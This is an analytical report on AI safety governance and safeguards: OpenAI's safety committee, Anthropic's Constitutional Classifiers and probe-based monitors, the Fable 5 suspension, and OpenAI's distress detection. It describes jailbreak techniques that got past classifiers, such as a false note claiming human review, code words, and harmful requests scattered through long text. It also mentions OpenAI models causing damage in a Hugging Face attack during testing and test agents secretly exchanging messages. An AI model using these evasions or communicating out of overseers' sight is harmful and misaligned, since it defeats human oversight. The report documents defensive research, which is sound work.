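OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent in September 2024 and appointed Kolter as chair. Sam Altman left the committee. Its other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

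These powers became part of agreements with two states in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company. Under a memorandum signed by OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the committee is part of the foundation and has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds.

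The chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out much the same terms. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter interprets the committee's remit broadly. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) quotes him on help with biological weapons, theft of a model's weights, agents that leak data after reading malicious text, and the effects of chatbots on mental health. Kolter had worked on attacks similar to the data leaks, but mental health is closer to trust and safety. He told O'Brien that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and would not say whether it had ever held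 up a release.

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and treats it as encouraging. The testimony shows that the committee has used its power, but nobody has published the names of the models, the dates or the reasons, so it is impossible to say whether the results of attack testing played any part.

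In September 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This happened after Kolter testified, and OpenAI's decision does not show that the committee demanded it.

A committee of part-time directors also depends heavily on what the company tells it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Nathan Calvin, who signed the report, had told O'Brien a year earlier that Kolter seemed a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people.

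In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models did the damage during testing, so a power to stop their release could not have prevented it. The committee's remit also covers model development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right. OpenAI has also not said whether staff told the committee about earlier signs of trouble, such as the messages that agents in separate test environments had been exchanging since May. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

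The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has since joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he is the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the two states had required.

### Kolter's ties to Gray Swan

Kolter's role at Gray Swan creates a potential conflict of interest, because he judges the safety of OpenAI's models while OpenAI is a partner in Gray Swan's contests. He might hesitate to upset a partner of his company, or favour demands for more red-teaming, which would help Gray Swan's business. Neither possibility is evidence that he has acted improperly.

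The public rules deal with this only in general terms. Keeping the chair off the company's board reduces one conflict, between the nonprofit's mission and the company's profits. The California memorandum also bars committee members from considering "any other interest" in safety decisions, which would include Gray Swan's. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, according to Not For Private Gain. So outsiders cannot tell whether Kolter steps aside when a decision involves Gray Swan's work.

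The OpenAI Foundation was more specific about Christiano, who also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models. As an adviser there, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. That protects the government's work from his ties to OpenAI. A similarly short statement could explain how OpenAI handles Kolter's ties to Gray Swan.

Other directors have commercial interests too. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors who served in September 2026, before Christiano joined, as having ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major OpenAI customer. The count leaves out Kolter. His connection is closer to the committee's work than a customer's is, because Gray Swan tests the safety of the models the committee reviews.

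### Virtue AI's founders at Meta

Meta hired Li, Song and Koyejo for Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. Virtue AI sold companies automated red-teaming, filters that check a model while it runs, and AI governance tools. Other members of its team moved too. The terms are not public. Axios describes the arrangement as the latest case of a company hiring a team without buying the whole start-up. Meta had done the same in March with Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build agents.

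Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the division, while Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR. An internal memo linked the new hires to products used by billions of people and to increasingly capable agents, and called keeping those systems safe "foundational".

Meta had reason to want such expertise, because its PromptGuard was one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues beat more than 90% of the time. Virtue AI also sold filters, but none was among the twelve defences in the study, so their resistance to the same attacks is unknown.

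The memo is good evidence that Meta wanted help with security, but showing that the founders have changed anything there would require a published test, a new safeguard or a paper with their names on it. Carlini described the assurances he received about publishing, and two attorneys general wrote Kolter's powers into agreements with OpenAI. Nothing comparable is public about what Meta promised Li, Song and Koyejo, or whether they can delay a product that fails their tests.

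## Anthropic's Safeguards organisation and its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that read users' messages to the company's model, Claude, and Claude's replies, and stop the exchange if it turns to forbidden subjects such as making chemical weapons. They are the clearest example of a safeguard that resembles both trust-and-safety work and adversarial machine learning research. Anthropic wrote rules, trained classifiers to apply them and counted how many harmless requests were blocked, as a platform would. It then paid outsiders to try to break the filters and judged the filters by whether anyone succeeded, as an attack researcher would.

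### From "trust and safety" to "safeguards"

Vinay Rao headed Anthropic's Safeguards organisation until April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao* lists his earlier work on safety systems for Google's advertising and webspam teams, the payments company Stripe, and Airbnb, and then at YouTube, where he ran analytics, detection and regulatory reporting. Spammers and fraudsters change their methods when a filter catches them, so Rao probably had more experience with adaptive opponents than Dave Willner, who had mainly written content rules. When Rao became chief technology officer of the nonprofit ROOST, it quoted him as saying that even established companies had built safety systems "under the pressure of a recent or imminent risk", with little time to design them.

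Anthropic was recruiting early on for the kind of trust-and-safety work that platforms do. In May 2023, it advertised on the Trust & Safety Professional Association's job board for someone to find malicious users and new kinds of abuse (*Trust and Safety Threat Investigator*, 2023). In January 2024, it advertised for a manager to run "scaled review workflows" and develop consistent audits of enforcement (*Trust and Safety Enforcement Lead*, 2024).

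The first classifier paper used the name "Safeguards Research Team" in January 2025, so Anthropic probably changed the name during 2024. Two undated copies of the same job advertisement mix the old and new names. Both have the title "Software Engineer, Safeguards", but one describes the role as "a trust and safety software engineer", while the other refers to "the Safeguards team" and lists the job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

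Anthropic gave no reason for the new name in any of these documents. The reason may be that "trust and safety" suggests policing users, whereas engineers in this job also had to detect unwanted behaviour by the models themselves. The platform work continued under the new name. In July 2026 the company advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity*. Meta also uses the word "integrity" in the title of its enforcement reports. Anthropic also advertised for a *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* to set up detection, review and escalation for trafficking and sextortion.

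Dave Orr succeeded Rao, a platform safety specialist, in the summer of 2025. The Information reports that Orr had led Google's work on building large language models into Google Assistant, and mentions no earlier job in trust and safety or attack research.

In early 2025, after publishing the classifiers, Anthropic announced a ten-person Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, to work on jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring, for misalignment as well as misuse. The wider Safeguards organisation remained responsible for usage policies and the systems that enforce them. The researchers expected to learn quickly from colleagues there whether their methods worked in practice.

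### How the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a threat model, as attack researchers recommend. The attacker is a person without expert training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. This person needs specific instructions, rather than general knowledge, for many separate steps and cannot tell whether an answer is correct. A jailbreak that works on one question would help them little, but a universal jailbreak could help them through the whole process. The team therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks its main goal.

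It built the filters in five steps:

1. The team writes a constitution, which is a list of forbidden and allowed content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
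3. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The team adds a large pool of harmless texts collected from outside contractors, so that the filters learn what ordinary requests look like.
5. The team trains one language model on this material to judge requests and another to judge answers.

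The answer filter has the harder job because Claude's replies appear on the screen as it writes them. The filter cannot wait for the end, so after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. In training, the filter tries to minimise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

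- *t*<sub>1:*T*</sub> is an answer of *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not.
- *p* is the filter's estimate after it has seen only the first *T′* tokens.
- *L*<sub>BCE</sub> is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label.
- *L*<sub>NTP</sub> is a penalty for predicting the next token badly. It discourages the model from losing its general command of language, and *λ* sets how much it counts.

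Because the sum covers every position in the answer, the filter does better if it recognises a harmful answer early.

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier learned mostly from text that people had labelled, with some synthetic examples for rare categories. Anthropic's method uses mostly synthetic examples. Each example is labelled according to the rule in the constitution that prompted it, so when the rules change, the team can edit the constitution and generate new training data. Far fewer people also have to read harmful text.

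### Paying people to break them

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which required getting answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

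Sharma and colleagues did not count one report that had at first looked like a complete success, because the classifier itself had worked. A fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens after the answer filter raised an alarm. Leaving the report out is reasonable for judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have had the answers.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The team therefore trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training. Anthropic reported that the filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

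People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that was too strict to release, while the modest refusal rate comes from a version they had not attacked. Anthropic reported that someone found a universal jailbreak in a further challenge.

### Government testers and ASL-3

Anthropic began using the classifiers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The levels are defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly capable models, and ASL-3 requires stronger protection against CBRN misuse and theft of the model. Sharma and colleagues say they developed the classifiers as part of Anthropic's commitments under this policy. The project therefore began with a forecast of what future models might be able to do, whereas platforms have usually written rules after seeing abuse.

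Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested several versions of the filters before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers unprotected models, documents about the design, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. This access put them close to the position of the fully informed attacker that adversarial machine learning assumes.

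These testers found more than the bounty hunters had. They discovered that text could get past the classifiers entirely if it included a false note that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed that flaw. They also found several universal jailbreaks, including one that an automated system had developed from a weaker attack. Another disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard system instead of blocking that one technique.

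The contrast supports Nicholas Carlini's case for testing against informed attackers, but it does not show how much the inside knowledge mattered, because the government teams were also specialists who worked with Anthropic over many months, sometimes in daily contact.

### The second generation

The original filters checked the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could hide harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text. Others had Claude use code words, such as "food flavoring" for a dangerous chemical. These disguises also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) caution in *Constitutional Classifiers++*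 that the large difference between the two attacks suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and Claude's answer together while Claude is writing. Compared with the original pair of filters, it had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in human tests, but it cost about 50% more to run. To save money, the team added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic first and passes on only the suspicious part, roughly 10%. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check.

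The team then found an even cheaper first check. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them:

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here *ψ*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the activations at token *t*, *W* for a set of learned weights and *b* for a learned constant. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe requires about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier requires 8 billion.

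A single odd word could trigger such a probe, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training. They also gave more weight to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise, it would learn to flag the harmless opening that a harmful answer may share with a harmless one.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system uses both. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

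The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious weakness is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Compute is shown relative to the original pair of filters.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
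| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The figures on added computation are the most convincing. Anthropic reports that its final system adds about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation, which makes it much easier to run the filters on all traffic.

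The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed between three and four serious weaknesses, so finding only one could partly be luck. These attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, and none produced a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the third design that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts working outside the bounty found one with automated tools and considerable effort.

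Anthropic also advertised an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the 0.38% in the first paper counted only refusals added to those Claude already made, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the new system flagged. In the 2026 comparison, the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement was about a third. The 0.05% may also include some harmful requests, so the false-positive rate could be slightly lower.

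Sharma, who wrote most of the 2026 paper, resigned on 9 February, weeks after it appeared. He wrote in his letter that "the time has come to move on" and said he wanted work closer to his values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. NDTV reported that some commentators suspected Anthropic had compromised on safety. They were interpreting a post that NDTV called cryptic, so their suspicion is weak evidence of any disagreement over the classifiers.

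### Where the parts came from

Anthropic's classifier papers show the influence of earlier research on attacks. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini and others to support their point that attackers respond to each new defence. Sharma and colleagues say their answer filter mitigates the automated jailbreak search that Carlini and Zico Kolter helped develop. Catherine Olsson, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, is a co-author of the first classifier paper. Carlini is not an author of either paper and joined Anthropic only after the first classifiers existed, so the company had adopted much of the field's way of testing before it hired the person best known for it.

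The paid contest also draws on the software industry's long-standing practice of offering bounties for security flaws. Anthropic used an existing bounty company to run its contest.

Anthropic stayed closer to platform practice on secrecy. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper "to preserve system security". Anthropic showed the design to government testers but kept parts of it from the public, so it got some of the benefit of informed attacks without helping every user prepare one.

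Moderation's influence on the filters themselves is harder to prove. The constitution, with its lists of forbidden and allowed content, looks like a platform policy with exemptions. The two-stage check resembles how platforms send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, and in its summary Anthropic compares it to passing a request to "a manager". Cunningham and colleagues discuss OpenAI's two-stage filters as related work in content moderation. But neither Rao nor Orr is an author of either classifier paper, and the name "constitution" recalls Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training a model with written principles. Safety researchers at Anthropic could have arrived at most of this design without help from colleagues who had worked at a platform.

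The influence of platform moderation is much clearer in the work around the filters, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. The organisation writes the usage policy, estimates how common particular harms are, and compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. It warns users or closes their accounts after repeated violations. When a classifier flags possible spam generation, the system can also add an instruction that changes how Claude responds. A platform moderating other people's posts does not have this option.

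Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. To detect it, Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction, then analyses the summaries for signs of account-level abuse. This gives investigators a wider view than the Constitutional Classifiers, which classify one exchange at a time.

Policy staff also test their rules with outside specialists. Before the 2024 US election, they worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner directing people to an authoritative voting site. The jailbreak tests would not have found this problem, because it could arise when Claude was answering an innocent question.

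### Fable 5 and the US government

Anthropic extended its filters beyond CBRN weapons when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. New classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier fired, the system passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. A small group of organisations that defend important software received Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

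Anthropic said the filters would fire in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made them overcautious with a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that they block anyway, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

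An external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Investigators need these records, although a filter can block a message without them.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, barring all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

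In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they give it a better argument because they address the most important question, which is what the attacker gained.

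The absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring for hacking than for weapons. Sharma and colleagues justified testing for universal jailbreaks by describing a novice who needs correct help with many steps. A skilled hacker may need help with only one, and can often check quickly whether an exploit works. A narrow jailbreak that exposed a serious flaw in widely used software could therefore do great damage. Nothing Anthropic disclosed about the Amazon case suggests it was nearly that serious, but a developer cannot dismiss a hacking jailbreak merely because it is narrow.

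The government lifted the controls on 30 June, having already let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't cover versions of the technique adapted to the new classifier. Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

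The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
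- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could learn the technique.

The scale keeps universality as one consideration among several. It also lets a trust and safety team decide which reports to handle first, which the team couldn't do from a simple verdict of "broken". The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

In August, Anthropic reduced its overcautious blocking of biology queries. It admitted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had knowingly launched with almost all of these queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent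 to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could again ask Fable about laboratory results or symptoms.

This was much the same work as adding a breastfeeding exemption to a nudity rule, but the boundary was harder to draw because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug research. To address this, it approves particular researchers for wider access, so how a request is handled depends partly on who is asking.

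Anthropic reported fewer false positives for a later version, Fable 5.1, than for Fable 5 at launch, although Fable 5.1's filters still fired more often than those on Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak.

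## Users in distress or planning violence

A platform moderator usually judges one post at a time. That works for a slur or an open threat, but someone who is losing touch with reality, or who has come to depend on a chatbot for company, may never send a message that breaks a rule. The signs can build up over weeks of conversation, and the chatbot's replies may be making things worse. Filters that judge a single exchange, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, have the same limit.

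### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, planning suicide, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) outlines the method. Staff wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and a detection system looked for the signs in real conversations.

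Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* presented the estimate for psychosis and mania alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. The table shows all three estimates alongside that figure.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
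| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the three groups would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one kind of sign. The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, at least 630,000 people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania each week.

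OpenAI gave no margin of error and warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. The main difficulty is that the signs are rare. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Counting the flags would give a share of 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote and said it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It did not publish its detector's precision or recall, or explain whether it had corrected the estimates for such errors.

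These figures measure prevalence, like Facebook's share of views that showed rule-breaking content. But Facebook's reviewers label a random sample. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with signs of psychosis or mania, which is probably why OpenAI relied on a detector. The detector's mistakes therefore affect the estimate.

Prevalence can't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Some people were ill before they opened the app, some may have opened it because they were ill, and others may have become worse or better through talking to it, but prevalence counts them all equally. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use chatbots, or compare what happens to users when the model's behaviour changes. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, since nobody could develop it without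 the product, but the estimate still doesn't show whether the attachment is harming the person. A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people return every week or new ones replace them.

A team can only measure the prevalence of a harm that it has already thought of. In written answers to US senators, Facebook (2021) listed the prevalence of objectionable content among the goals of staff who develop its apps, alongside safety, security and engagement. OpenAI's Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app for two and a half years until July 2021, later told Wired that Meta had not done well at "actually anticipating the risks that our products would create in society" (Paoli, 2025).

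Simo had joined OpenAI as its chief executive of applications a few months before that interview, and mental health was one of her first projects there. She had a reason to emphasise the contrast between her old employer and her new one, but she was also criticising her own time in charge. Her "we" includes the executives who built the product, so the remark is poor evidence that Facebook's trust and safety staff had failed to see risks coming.

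She also told Wired that new behaviours emerged every week from features OpenAI had launched, each bringing "another safety challenge to address". This suggests that OpenAI was mostly reacting to problems rather than anticipating them. Only in October 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT, did OpenAI decide to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

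### Writing rules for the reply

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy team. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She may have worked earlier at Facebook as a product policy manager for integrity. The Org's *Andrea V* lists that job in a directory entry for someone in model safety at OpenAI, but it omits the surname, so the identification is only probable.

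The team's job advertisements are better evidence of platform methods. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes a team that writes taxonomies and evaluation criteria, with mental health and teenagers' safety among its main subjects. Another advertisement, copied in Teal's *Model Policy Manager*, is for someone to build "gold sets" (examples with agreed labels), write guidance for labellers, calibrate their judgments and settle disagreements. Platforms use the same routine to keep thousands of moderators consistent.

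A chat model also needs rules for what to say when it declines a request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which Vallone co-wrote, therefore separates a content policy that defines unsafe requests from a behaviour policy that sets out how to answer them. A request for criminal advice might get a brief apology and a refusal. Someone asking about ways to hurt themselves should get a "soft refusal" that acknowledges how they feel but withholds the information.

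Human labellers had applied such distinctions unreliably. In one experiment, some of them preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting this would have meant collecting new labels. Mu and her co-authors instead broke the behaviour policy into simple statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the estimates change the reward that the chatbot receives in training:

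$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

- *p* is the conversation so far, and *c* is a possible reply.
- *R*<sub>rm</sub> is the ordinary reward for being helpful.
- *φ*<sub>*i*</sub> is a number describing the reply, usually the probability that one of the *N* statements, or a combination of them, is true.
- *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight the researchers' system learns for that number. A fault such as judgmental language should lower the total.

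The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand to tune the grading. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. A model trained only to be helpful already scored 95.8, so most of the advantage over human feedback came from avoiding needless refusals. The grading also needed a capable model. The smallest model judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest did so 94% of the time.

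A year later, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, with Vallone and Saachi Jain among the co-authors, changed what the model had to judge. Earlier training had taught it to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. People who hid a bad purpose could get a full answer, and people with a good one could get nothing. The new method scores the reply. It gives each one a mark between 0 and 1 for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, and multiplies them:

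$$r = h \cdot s$$

A very helpful but clearly dangerous answer earns a reward of 0, because *s* is 0. A safe answer that covers only part of the question might earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes supporting the user's wellbeing and suggesting alternatives, so a good refusal can earn a high reward. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should, under the policy, refuse to give even general information.

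OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, it made models safer when a request's purpose was unclear and more helpful overall. Those prompts concerned crime, hate, erotic content and private data, so the results do not show how well the method works for people in distress. Both methods also score individual replies, and a conversation can go badly even if each reply looks acceptable.

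OpenAI applied this kind of rule-writing to distress in an update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some writing ideal answers and others rating replies. OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies fell by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and by about 80% where users seemed too attached to ChatGPT. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the subject.

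The automated tests show much larger gains, but those gains are harder to trust. On the test for psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly, and the difference exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use. Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so a model can score 93% against OpenAI's written standard and still give many answers that a particular psychiatrist would reject.

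Vallone moved to Anthropic in January 2026, joining the alignment team under Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI until 2024. The team was an unusual destination for someone whose work resembled content policy, but it suits the problem, because when a chatbot encourages a person's delusions, the fault is in the model's behavior, which is closer to misalignment than to ordinary misuse.

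OpenAI continued the work after she left. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals with risks that build up. The company trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user had said earlier. For serious cases, it also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. A question that looks innocent may therefore get a more careful answer because of something the user wrote a week earlier.

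OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in giving safe replies in long conversations about suicide or self-harm, and a 16% improvement in those about harming others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. Unlike someone whose post has been removed and who can appeal, a user who doesn't know about a mistaken note can't challenge it.

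### The account OpenAI banned before a school shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected it in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not report it, because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account,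 which its system for catching banned users had missed.

Two months after the ban, OpenAI published a version of its rule in *Helping people when they need it most*. Reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The company did not refer people at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria allowed for the possibility that someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have reported the account under these criteria. Her wording suggests that the change came before the attack, but she did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led to a report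 in time.

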